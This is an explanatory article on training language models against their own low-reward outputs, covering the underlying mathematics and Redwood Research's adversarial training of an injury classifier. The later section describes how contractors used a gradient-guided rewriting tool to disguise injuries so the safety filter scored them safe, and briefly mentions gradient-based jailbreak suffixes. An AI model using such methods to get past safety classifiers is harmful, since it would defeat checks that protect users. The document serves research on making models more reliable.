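# Adversarial Training on Filtered Model Samples: Selecting Bad Outputs by Reward and the Effect on Rare Failures

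## What it means to train a model against its own filtered bad outputs

Adversarial training on filtered model samples is a way to make a language model's worst outputs less frequent. Developers draw many outputs from the model, score each one with a second model, select those that score below a set level, and use them in further training. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a system on cases that it handles badly. Any version should be judged on whether bad outputs that were already rare became rarer, and whether the model stayed useful for everything else. Few researchers have tested the simplest version, which uses a fixed cut-off score, and their tests are small. Much of the evidence comes from closely related methods.

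### The policy and the reward model

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the output ends. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is therefore a product:

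p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, this distribution is called the policy, p.

Outputs are sampled at random, so the same prompt can give different outputs, some much worse than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled outputs for requests for dangerous information, such as how to make chlorine gas. The model refused some of these requests in most samples but occasionally gave useful instructions. An undesirable output like this is a failure, and the failure probability, Z, is the chance that a single output sampled for a given prompt is a failure. Z is the sum of the probabilities of many different failing texts. Any particular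 long text is rare, even when each of its tokens is likely. For example, an output of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, occurs about once in 38,000 samples.

To pick out failures automatically, developers need a score. A reward model, r, takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, higher for better outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build one. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better. Developers then train a network so that the difference between its two scores predicts the choice:

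probability that people prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

The formula predicts an even split when two outputs have equal scores, and when one leads by two points, it predicts that people will choose that output about 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A score of −5 therefore has no fixed meaning, and developers have to choose a new reward threshold, η, for each reward model. Most experiments on this subject define a failure simply as an output with r below η. This definition is convenient, but it inherits the reward model's mistakes, so a harmful output with a good score does not count as a failure.

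### How REINFORCE changes the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to raise its average reward. The simplest algorithm for this is REINFORCE. It draws outputs from the current policy, scores them, and changes the model's parameters in the direction

average over sampled outputs of (r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log p(y | x)

The term ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more likely. The multiplier in front of it sets how far to move, and whether to move forwards or backwards. The baseline b is a typical reward for the prompt, often the average reward of the other outputs in the same group. Suppose four outputs score 2, 1, 1 and −4. The baseline for the last one is the average of 2, 1 and 1, or about 1.3. Its multiplier is therefore about −5.3, and training lowers its probability sharply. The output that scored 2 has a multiplier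 of about 2.7, so training raises its probability.

A bad output that appears in the sample therefore gets a strong correction, but an output that does not appear has no term of its own in the sum. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that the missing output's probability can change only indirectly, by two routes.

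Training on common outputs can change the probability of a rare one, partly because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a policy has three possible outputs: a good answer at 70%, a dull answer at 29.9% and an abusive one at 0.1%. If training raises the good answer to 80% and the other two keep their proportions, the abusive one falls to about 0.067%. But if the sample contains the dull answer with a below-average reward, and training instead cuts that answer from 29.9% to 20% while the other two keep their proportions, the abusive one rises to about 0.114%.

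The training can also work through generalisation. Different outputs depend on the same parameters, so lowering the probability of one insult will often lower that of similar insults. This effect can be large, but nobody controls which outputs it affects, and a failure unlike anything in the sample may not become any less likely.

Zhao and colleagues point out that as RLHF improves the policy, low-reward outputs come up less often and so receive fewer direct corrections. Newer algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limit the size of each step and estimate the baseline differently, but they too train the policy on its own recent outputs.

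### The KL penalty

Training for reward alone tends to spoil a model. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure finds text that scores well and reads badly: repeated phrases, say, or a sudden switch of language. The standard protection is to charge the policy for moving away from p₀, the model it was before this training began. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

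KL(p ‖ p₀) = average, over outputs drawn from p, of log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when p often produces text that p₀ would almost never produce. Training maximises average reward minus a KL penalty, c × KL(p ‖ p₀), where c is the penalty's coefficient. Papers write this coefficient in different ways, and Zhao and colleagues use 1/β. According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common as developers have turned to training models for reasoning, and many developers drop them. They are still normal in RLHF work on failures.

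The penalty also limits how rare a failure can become. Lambert shows that optimising this objective perfectly would multiply each output's original probability by exp(r/c), which is never zero, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. With c = 2, an output that scores ten points below another ends up about 150 times rarer relative to it than it was originally. If every other output scored ten points higher, a one-in-a-thousand failure would settle near one in 150,000. Training on ordinary samples may approach that level very slowly, for the reason already given.

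### Why rare failures matter

Even a failure rate of one in 150,000 can mean many failures when a system is heavily used. A model that produces a billion outputs a day and fails once in a million will fail about a thousand times a day. A billion is a realistic figure: United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* put ChatGPT's traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025.

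Ordinary testing usually misses failures this rare. Jones and colleagues note that safety evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of a thousand outputs would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99.9% of the time. The thousand daily failures would be tolerable if they were clumsy jokes, but even one may be too many for the most serious harms, such as working instructions for a weapon.

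### Finding prompts and selecting outputs

How often a model fails in use depends on which prompts people send and how often the model fails on each one. Jones and colleagues find that the risk is often concentrated in the few prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Adversarial training can therefore start by searching for prompts that are likely to cause failures or by searching for bad outputs to a given prompt.

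Most published methods search for prompts. In red-teaming, people or another language model write requests meant to provoke failures. Other methods are more mechanical, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly uses the target model's gradients to choose replacements for them until the model gives the forbidden answer. These searches produce inputs for which Z is high.

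Output selection starts with a fixed prompt and looks for bad outputs that the policy might give to it, however rarely. The prompt can be hostile, or it can be an ordinary question that the policy answers badly once in a hundred thousand times. A search for attacks would be unlikely to find such a question.

The two kinds of work are complementary, because a developer who has found a dangerous prompt still needs examples of the failures it causes. As far as Zhao and colleagues know, existing adversarial training gets these examples by sampling outputs from the policy and filtering them automatically. They liken this to rejection sampling, a statistical technique that draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards every draw that fails a test. The remaining draws follow the original distribution restricted to what passes. Here the test is for badness, so the outputs kept are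 the policy's own failures, in the proportions in which the policy produces them.

### The loop

In the basic procedure, the developer samples several outputs from the current policy for each training prompt and scores them with the reward model. The developer keeps only the outputs with a reward below η, called the filtered samples, and uses them in a training step. After the update, the developer samples new outputs from the updated policy and repeats the process.

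New samples are drawn each time because the model's failures can change during training. Once training has made one sort of bad output negligible, another may account for most of the remaining failures, and only the current policy's outputs will show which. A fixed collection of bad text cannot reflect these changes. Zhao and colleagues contrast this approach with unlearning, where developers usually know in advance what they want the model to forget, and with methods that train directly on a stored set of human preferences. Such methods may not protect against failures missing from the data.

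Choosing the reward threshold η takes judgement. Zhao and colleagues read outputs by hand and set η low enough that nearly every output scoring below it was egregiously bad. They accepted missing some bad outputs because a higher threshold would also have caught nonsense and irrelevant replies, which score poorly but aren't dangerous.

The loop leaves open what the training step does with a bad output once it has one. Researchers have done four rather different things:

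- They train a filter on the bad outputs. A separate classifier learns to recognise failures, and the system throws away any output that the classifier flags and draws another. The policy itself need not change.
- They keep the bad outputs as labelled examples. Each text goes into the training data with a marker for its reward level, so that the policy learns what low-reward and high-reward text look like. In use, the system always supplies the marker for the highest level.
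- They treat a bad output as evidence about its prompt. The prompt has exposed a weakness, so training teaches a good answer to it, and the bad text has then served its purpose.
- They lower the probability of the bad outputs directly. Ordinary fine-tuning raises log p(y | x) for texts that the developer wants, and this method takes the same step in reverse. Zhao and colleagues combine it with REINFORCE, which keeps up the average reward in the meantime.

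Only the last of these directly lowers the policy's probability of producing the failure. It is also the least precise, because lowering the probability of one text does not determine which other texts become more likely.

### Keeping the worst instead of the best

In language-model training, "rejection sampling" usually means drawing several outputs for each prompt, keeping the ones with the highest reward, and fine-tuning the model on those, which is close to the opposite of training against filtered bad outputs. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and lists Meta's Llama 2 Chat and OpenAI's WebGPT among the systems whose developers used it. In successful cases, ten to thirty outputs per prompt, or somewhat more, have been enough.

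Lambert illustrates the selection with made-up rewards for five prompts and four outputs each. The same numbers can go through a filter for bad outputs, with the threshold at 0.35:

| Prompt | Rewards of the four outputs | Kept when selecting the best | Kept when selecting below 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | none |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
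| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Fine-tuning on the third column raises the probability of good answers and affects the bad ones only indirectly, much as REINFORCE affects outputs it has not sampled. There is always something to train on, because every group of outputs has a best member, however poor the policy, and a group of thirty will nearly always include a decent answer. The last column can be empty, as it already is for prompt 2, and it shrinks further as the policy improves. Thirty outputs will almost never include a one-in-a-million failure.

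## How a reward threshold reweights the training distribution

A filter for bad outputs keeps only failures, so each failure makes up a much larger share of the training data than of the policy's own output. The increase is greater for prompts where failures are rarer, which affects how strongly training changes the policy's behavior on one prompt compared with another.

### What the filter keeps

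Let 1[r < η] equal 1 when an output's reward is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The failure probability for a prompt x is then a sum over all possible outputs:

Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) × 1[r(x, y) < η]

The chance that a draw is a particular output y and also survives the filter is p(y | x) × 1[r(x, y) < η]. The chance that a draw survives at all is Z(x). Dividing one by the other gives the distribution of the surviving samples, σ:

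σ(y | x) = p(y | x) × 1[r(x, y) < η] / Z(x)

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with an insult 0.08% of the time and a threat 0.02% of the time, and only these two answers score below the threshold η. Then Z is 0.1%, and the filtered samples are 80% insults and 20% threats. The filter multiplies both probabilities by 1/Z, or 1,000, and leaves their ratio at four to one. The ratio would be the same if the threat scored far lower than the insult, because both would still be below η.

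Each draw is kept with probability Z, so getting one kept sample takes 1/Z draws on average, or 1,000 in this case. About one time in twenty, it takes more than three times that many.

Finding a failure takes more draws as training succeeds. Suppose that each failure the developer finds and trains against halves Z. Starting from 10%, ten failures bring Z just below 0.01%. The first takes 10 draws on average, the second 20 and the tenth 5,120, for a total of 10,230. The next halving takes another 10,240. Weighting the samples differently can change how strongly the training responds to a failure, but it can't make the policy produce one sooner.

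### Why exact filtering minimises the logarithm of Z

Gradient ascent on bad samples moves the policy against the average of ∇ log p(y | x) over σ. A short calculation shows which quantity this step reduces:

∇ log Z = ∇Z / Z

= (Σ over failures of ∇p(y | x)) / Z

= (Σ over failures of p(y | x) × ∇ log p(y | x)) / Z

= average over σ of ∇ log p(y | x)

The first line applies the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The second holds because Z is the sum of the failures' probabilities, and the reward model, which determines which outputs count as failures, is fixed during the step. The third applies the logarithm rule again to each output's probability, and the last follows from the definition of σ. Lowering the log-probability of exactly filtered samples is therefore gradient descent on log Z.

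Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived this identity for correct answers, which training is meant to make more likely. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same result and built a training method on it. The algebra works for any fixed set of outputs, so it also applies to failures, except that training steps in the opposite direction to make them less likely.

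A developer could instead subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every failure and train as usual. The average reward then falls by λZ, so the training minimises Z itself. Its gradient is

∇Z = Z × average over σ of ∇ log p(y | x)

For a single prompt, this gradient points in the same direction as the previous one, but its length is multiplied by Z. Under a fixed penalty, cutting the failure probability from 10% to 5% improves the objective by 0.05λ, while cutting it from 0.01% to 0.005% improves it by only 0.00005λ. With the logarithm, either halving improves the objective by 0.69λ.

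With only one prompt and no other goal, this difference would affect only the speed of training. Davis and Recht point out that with a single question, maximising any increasing function of the success probability is the same problem. In practice, the average-reward term and the other prompts act on the same parameters as the penalty, and they soon outweigh a penalty that shrinks in proportion to Z.

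### The equivalent change to the reward

Exact filtering also amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward. An average over σ equals an average over the policy in which each output counts 1[r < η]/Z times. Substituting this into the combined training step, with REINFORCE to raise the average reward and the penalty weight λ on the filtered samples, gives

average over p of (r − b) × ∇ log p − λ × average over σ of ∇ log p

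= average over p of (r − (λ/Z(x)) × 1[r < η] − b) × ∇ log p

On average, training against exactly filtered samples has the same effect as deducting λ/Z points from every failure, where Z is the prompt's failure rate, an equivalence that Zhao and colleagues derive in a more general form. With λ at 0.1, the deduction is 1 point on a prompt that fails 10% of the time and 1,000 points on a prompt that fails 0.01% of the time. The average deduction per draw is 0.1 on both prompts because the larger deduction applies proportionately less often.

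For a single prompt, the factor 1/Z could be part of λ, as Zhao and colleagues note, although λ would then need updating as Z fell. With several prompts, no single value of λ works. A value large enough to deduct 1,000 points from the very rare failures would also deduct 1,000 points from the common ones, and one output in ten would receive that penalty. Zhao and colleagues dropped the factor when they built a simple reward transformation as a baseline for their own method.

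The factor also affects how rare training can make a failure under a KL penalty. A fixed deduction of λ can reduce the failure probability by at most a factor of exp(λ/c). A deduction of λ/Z has no such limit, because it grows as the failure becomes rarer. Removing every failure from a policy that originally failed once in a thousand samples requires a KL divergence of only 0.001, while log Z falls without limit. In theory, exact filtering would therefore drive the failure probability to zero, but this assumes an unlimited supply of filtered samples.

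### Two prompts and five samples

Suppose a model fails on prompt A 10% of the time and on prompt B 0.01% of the time, and both prompts appear equally often in training. A prompt's weight is the multiplier on the average of ∇ log p over its failures. A fixed penalty weights the prompts by their failure probabilities, so A counts 1,000 times as much as B. Exact filtering weights them equally, but getting one kept sample takes an average of 10 draws for A and 10,000 for B.

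Training runs use far fewer samples than that. In their experiments with a small chat model, Zhao and colleagues drew five outputs per prompt at each step. A developer with five samples can average ∇ log p over whichever failures turn up and skip the prompt if there are none. Any failure that does turn up is a genuine draw from σ, so the step points in the right direction on average. The prompt's weight is therefore just the chance of finding at least one failure in N samples, 1 − (1 − Z)^N:

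| Samples per prompt | Chance of a failure, prompt A | Chance of a failure, prompt B | Weight of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000:1 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.05% | 819:1 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 199:1 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 10.5:1 |
| 6,900 | nearly 100% | 50% | 2:1 |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 1.05:1 |

With one sample, filtering is equivalent to a fixed penalty. With five samples, most of the imbalance remains, and about 6,900 are needed for a 50% chance of seeing at least one failure on B.

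Tajwar and colleagues give the general rule, again for successes. The gradient of the exact logarithm multiplies ∇Z by 1/Z, whereas averaging over the successes in N samples multiplies it by (1 − (1 − Z)^N)/Z. This second factor is close to N for a very rare event and never exceeds N, so the effective deduction for a failure is at most λN. With λ at 0.1 and five samples, B's failures lose half a point on average instead of 1,000. The KL penalty also sets a floor again, since with c at 2, losing half a point makes a failure only about 1.3 times rarer than with no deduction.

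Their analysis also shows that training on N samples optimises a weighted sum instead of log Z. When applied to failures, training raises the chance that one sample is free of failures, plus half the chance that two samples both are, plus a third of the chance that three all are, and so on up to N. Nearly every set of five outputs from prompt B is already free of failures, so training can raise the sum very little for that prompt.

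All of this depends on averaging the failures separately for each prompt. If the developer instead pools the failures from every prompt and weights each text equally, prompt A supplies 1,000 texts for every one from B, however many samples the developer draws, and the training minimises Z, as it does under a fixed penalty. Tajwar and colleagues make the corresponding point about successes. Dividing by the number of successes brings the objective closer to the logarithm as the number of samples grows, whereas dividing by the total number of samples leaves the objective unchanged, so more samples only reduce the noise.

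Knowing Z in advance would not help much. A developer could multiply each failure on B by the correct factor, but with five samples the step would be zero 1,999 times out of 2,000. The remaining step would train on one text with a weight of about 2,000, which could easily wreck the model. Davis and Recht describe a more stable method, in which the developer keeps drawing until they have a set number of acceptable samples. This method follows the exact gradient of the logarithm, but on prompt B each kept sample would still take 10,000 draws on average.

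Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular variant of REINFORCE, reweights prompts in another way. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When the reward is pass or fail, this multiplies ∇Z by 1/√(Z(1 − Z)), given enough samples, so A would count about 33 times as much as B. With five samples, Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives a ratio of about 950:1. A group without any failures has identical rewards, so GRPO makes no update for it.

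Equal weighting may not be the right goal. If people send A and B equally often, all but about one in a thousand failures come from A, and a fixed penalty directly minimises the total number of failures. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain success probability, and they expect the best choice to depend on the context. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in a few prompts, which also favours working on A first. The case for the logarithm is stronger when a single failure on any prompt would be serious, or when training has already dealt with prompts like A and the fixed penalty has become too weak to affect the rest.

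### Importance weights

Filtering discards every output that passes the reward threshold. A developer can instead keep all the samples and use importance weights to count some more than others. To estimate an average over a distribution σ using samples from another distribution q, the developer weights each sample y by σ(y)/q(y). If an output makes up 4% of σ but 1% of q, each copy counts four times.

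Calculating this ratio requires Z, which the developer usually doesn't know. Self-normalised importance sampling avoids the need for Z by calculating an unnormalised weight for each sample and dividing it by the total for the batch. The resulting estimate is somewhat biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of samples grows. Zhao, Brekelmans, Makhzani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that the average of the unnormalised weights is an unbiased estimate of Z.

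If the samples come from the policy itself, the unnormalised weight for the threshold target is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. Dividing by the total gives equal weight to each failure in the batch, which is the per-prompt averaging described above. The average unnormalised weight is the fraction of samples that failed. If none failed, the total is zero, so the weights can't be normalised and the prompt gives no training signal.

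### The tilted distribution

The tilted distribution replaces the cut-off with a smooth preference for low rewards:

σ_β(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(−β r(x, y)) / Z_β(x)

Here Z_β is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and β sets the strength of the preference. At β = 0 the tilted distribution is the policy itself. At β = 1, an output that scores one point lower than another is weighted about 2.7 times as heavily, and one that scores ten points lower about 22,000 times as heavily. The earlier derivation also holds with exp(−βr) in place of the indicator, so lowering the probability of exact samples from the tilted distribution minimises the logarithm of the policy's average value of exp(−βr). When β is large, very low rewards dominate this average.

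Unlike the threshold, the tilt takes account of how bad a failure is. It also behaves differently when the batch contains no failure. Suppose that a developer draws two batches of five outputs from the policy, with η at −5 and β at 1:

| Rewards in the batch | Weights with the threshold | Weights with the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 0, −6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.000, 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.995 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0, 1 | none | 0.06, 0.16, 0.16, 0.45, 0.16 |

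The two methods nearly agree on the first batch. In the second, the threshold gives no signal, but the tilted weights still sum to one, so the whole penalty falls on ordinary outputs. Nearly half of it falls on the output with a reward of 0, which may be an acceptable answer. On prompt B, 1,999 out of every 2,000 batches of five would be like the second batch.

Those updates still have some use. The average of ∇ log p over the policy's own samples is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. An equal push on every sample therefore cancels out over many batches, and only the differences between the weights have a lasting effect. In the second batch, the output with a reward of 0 has more than an equal share of the weight, so it tends to lose probability to the others. The tilt acts much like extra REINFORCE training with more emphasis on the lower rewards. This may make failures rarer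 if they resemble mediocre outputs, but it does not act on them directly.

Zhao and colleagues chose the tilt for their main experiments after it did better than the threshold in limited tests. They suspect the threshold did worse partly because of its missing signal.

The tilt also needs a suitable β, and the suitable value changes during training. Suppose that for prompt B, ordinary outputs all score 1, failures all score −6, and the failure probability is one in 10,000. Failures then make up about 10% of the tilted distribution at β = 1 and 99% at β = 2. If training reduces the failure probability to one in a million, their share at β = 2 falls to about 55%, whereas with the threshold it stays at 100%.

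Even with a good β, a small batch misrepresents the tilted distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate for a distribution σ using samples from q needs roughly exp(KL(σ ‖ q)) samples. If q is the policy and σ is the threshold distribution, every failure is 1/Z times as likely under σ as under q. The divergence is then log(1/Z), so the required number is about 1/Z, which is also the average number of draws needed to get one filtered sample. The tilt on prompt B at β = 2 needs about 8,800 samples, so the smooth weighting saves very little sampling.

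Chatterjee and Diaconis also note that, with too few samples, the self-normalised estimate very probably puts all its weight on outputs that may make up only a small part of the target distribution. On prompt B at β = 2, ordinary outputs make up less than 1% of the tilted distribution, yet they receive all the weight in 99.95% of batches of five. This problem can't be detected from the weights, which can look even in a batch without a failure. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution that the variance measured from the samples is also an unreliable test of whether an estimate has converged.

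### Using many thresholds

The method in Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues' *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a compromise. They object that a single threshold treats all rewards on the same side of it as equivalent, so they average the log-probability of exceeding a threshold over all possible thresholds. They aim to make rare, excellent outputs more common, but the calculation can be reversed to penalize low-reward outputs. At each reward level, the sampled outputs below that level share one unit of penalty equally, and each output's total penalty is the sum of its shares over all the levels above it.

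In the table's first batch, counting levels up to 2, the output at −6 receives a penalty of 6.75, the output at 0 receives 0.75, those at 1 receive 0.25 each, and the best output receives none. In the second batch, the largest penalty is 1.25. The total penalty falls from 8 in the first batch to 2 in the second, which contains no failure, so an ordinary batch still provides some signal, but a weaker one. The tilted weights, by contrast, add up to one in both batches. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the method only on high rewards, in tasks such as maze navigation and speeding up code, so its effect on rare failures is unknown. The method also could respond to a rare output only if that output appeared in the batch.

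### Sampling from somewhere other than the policy

The samples can come from a proposal model q instead of the policy. If q failed half the time on prompt B, it would supply a failure every two draws instead of every 10,000. The unnormalised weight for the threshold target would then be p(y | x) × 1[r < η] / q(y | x). This corrects for differences in how often q and the policy produce each failure, so a failure that q produces often but the policy hardly ever produces would get a small weight.

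Research on rare events outside machine learning gives some idea of how much a good proposal distribution can reduce the number of samples needed. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied systems with random Gaussian noise and a hard threshold that defines the rare event. The classical approach tilts the noise towards the most likely way for the event to happen and corrects with importance weights. They show that its relative error grows only very slowly as the event becomes rarer. Their formula implies that if the event's probability fell from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, keeping the same relative error would require only about 1.4 times as many samples, compared with 10,000 times as many for plain sampling.

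Their guarantees require a smooth boundary around the event and a single most likely way for it to happen. A language model can fail in many unrelated ways, and nobody knows in advance which is the most likely. Li and colleagues note that tilting toward a point that does not dominate can make the estimate worse than plain sampling would. A proposal model that has learned only one kind of failure carries a similar risk, because it will rarely produce the others, and importance weights cannot correct for outputs that are never sampled.

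## The filtered story generator: an early test of adversarial training for very low failure rates

A threshold on a model's score can catch only the failures that the model scores badly. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, targeted the failures that such a threshold misses. They worked with a filter that screened the output of a story generator. They paid people to write harmful text that the filter scored as safe, and then retrained the filter on that text, leaving the generator unchanged. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment.

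### The task

The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. Injuries represented catastrophes in this test because ordinary people can recognise them but no simple program can check for them. A continuation counted as a failure if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

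The researchers built the generator by fine-tuning GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, on fan fiction. About 2.4% of its continuations of ordinary prompts contained an injury. The classifier was DeBERTa, a model with 304 million parameters. Given a prompt and a continuation, it estimated the probability of injury, so a higher score was worse, the reverse of a reward. The system sampled continuations until one scored below a threshold, and produced nothing if it rejected 100.

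The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 snippets labelled by contractors, each made up of a prompt and a continuation. Few randomly chosen passages contain injuries, so they searched for passages that were likely to, such as those that included the word "sliced" and mentioned a weapon but no food. This raised the share of training snippets with injuries to 10%. When a contractor was unsure about a snippet, the researchers treated it as containing an injury.

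### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote their own prompts and continuations on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, if they still believed it described an injury. This gave 1,492 training examples.

The second round used GPT-3, a larger language model, to paraphrase those examples. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that the classifier rejected and kept sampling until they had five to ten accepted ones for each original. This is also a form of filtered sampling, but it keeps the texts that score well. Contractors then labeled the accepted paraphrases, because the classifier might have missed an injury or GPT-3 might have removed it from the story. Only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases used in training contained an injury.

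For the third round, the researchers built a rewriting tool. Contractors started from a snippet with an injury and tried to disguise the injury. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ordered by how far each would lower the classifier's score. It also used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words with the most influence on the score. In one recorded session, 23 minutes of rewriting lowered the score of a passage about searching through a hundred bodies from 67% to 0.2%. The third round added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious.

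After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. They removed one ordinary snippet at random for every adversarial one they added, so the training sets for all four classifiers were the same size. Adversarial snippets made up about 11% of the last training set.

### How strict the filter could be

The researchers wanted the lowest threshold they could use without making the stories noticeably worse. They showed contractors pairs of continuations from the unfiltered generator and asked which was better, counting a tie as half a win for each. They could then simulate any threshold by keeping only the continuations it would accept and counting how often those had won. They chose the lowest threshold at which the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the filtered output's win rate was above 48%, where a win rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality.

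The chosen thresholds were close to 0.2%, about 25 times stricter than the 5% that contractors had to beat when they wrote the training examples. Ziegler and colleagues then checked the result directly on 5,000 prompts and measured how each classifier performed on about 100,000 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury:

| Training data | Threshold | Harmless continuations rejected | Win rate against unfiltered output | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered outputs (95% interval) |
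|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 0.174% | 25.5% | 49.3% | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| + manual attacks | 0.208% | 27.0% | 49.6% | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| + paraphrases | 0.174% | 27.8% | 49.2% | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 0.18% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, and raters hardly noticed. In use, it rejected 50–60% of all draws, because the system keeps drawing on the difficult prompts, where most continuations describe someone getting hurt. The average output therefore took two to two and a half draws. For a few prompts, including one in which a character has just said that someone died in his arms, none of the 100 draws passed. The researchers counted these prompts as losses for the filtered system.

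The filter may reduce quality this little only in storytelling. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler agreed that a story can go in many equally good directions, so discarding some of them does little harm. He expected a strict filter to reduce quality more on tasks with fewer acceptable answers. The quality test was also easy in other ways. Raters judged a single added sentence, and Ziegler thought a longer story written under the filter would probably get boring. An early mistake had also put too much fan fiction about one character, Alex Rider, in the generator's training data, which may have lowered the standard the filtered output had to match.

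### Attacks became harder

The researchers measured robustness by how long contractors needed to get an injury past the filter at its strict threshold. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average against the first classifier and 26 minutes against the last. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes respectively, although the 44-minute figure is rough, with a 95% interval of 31 to 67.

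The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that contractors had designed for earlier classifiers. Attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that training had introduced few new weaknesses.

Even after the doubling, the filter was still easy to beat for anyone with half an hour and the right tool. Many of the contractors' successes were borderline cases, in which the text only hinted at an injury. But after about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers got past the filter with a more blatant continuation, in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

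### The failure rate on ordinary stories

Even the first classifier, which had seen no adversarial examples, cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to an estimated 3.0 in 100,000, about an 800-fold reduction, through ordinary training and a very strict threshold. After all three rounds of attacks, the estimate was 2.2 in 100,000, and Ziegler and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the two.

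The estimates are a little higher than the raw count of two misses in 100,000 snippets would suggest, because of the repeated draws. For a given prompt, the chance that the filtered system outputs an injury is

chance that a draw is injurious and accepted / chance that a draw is accepted

Suppose one in 10,000 sampled continuations contains an injury that the classifier misses. If the classifier accepts 90% of continuations, the filtered system fails about 0.011% of the time. If the prompt is a battle scene and the classifier accepts only 5%, the system fails 0.2% of the time, because it draws 20 continuations on average and each is another chance to miss an injury. The researchers therefore drew 100 extra continuations per prompt to estimate how often the classifier accepted one, and weighted each test snippet by the inverse of that rate. Some snippets counted up to 100 times as much as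 others.

So the whole comparison depends on the four snippets that at least one of the four classifiers missed, and on their weights. The researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious, in which a character vows not to die forgotten, then sighs, "Not like Alex." The first classifier missed this snippet and the last one caught it. But the last one missed a remark that Logan "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, which could mean he was hurt, ill, or drunk, and the first had caught that one. Both missed a passing mention of somebody's past life. The classifier trained on paraphrases missed the same two snippets as the first classifier, but its estimate was 3.4 instead of 3.0, purely because of the weights.

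The true rates could also be well above the estimates. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the test prompts, and resampling can't produce a kind of failure that the test set lacks. They warn that they may have missed a few failures on heavily weighted prompts. The labels were uncertain too. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 of the test snippets, far more than the two or three misses at issue, and a third person settled the disagreements.

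### Why the two measures came apart

There were too few misses to reveal a real improvement. If adversarial training had halved the failure rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a drop that could easily happen by chance.

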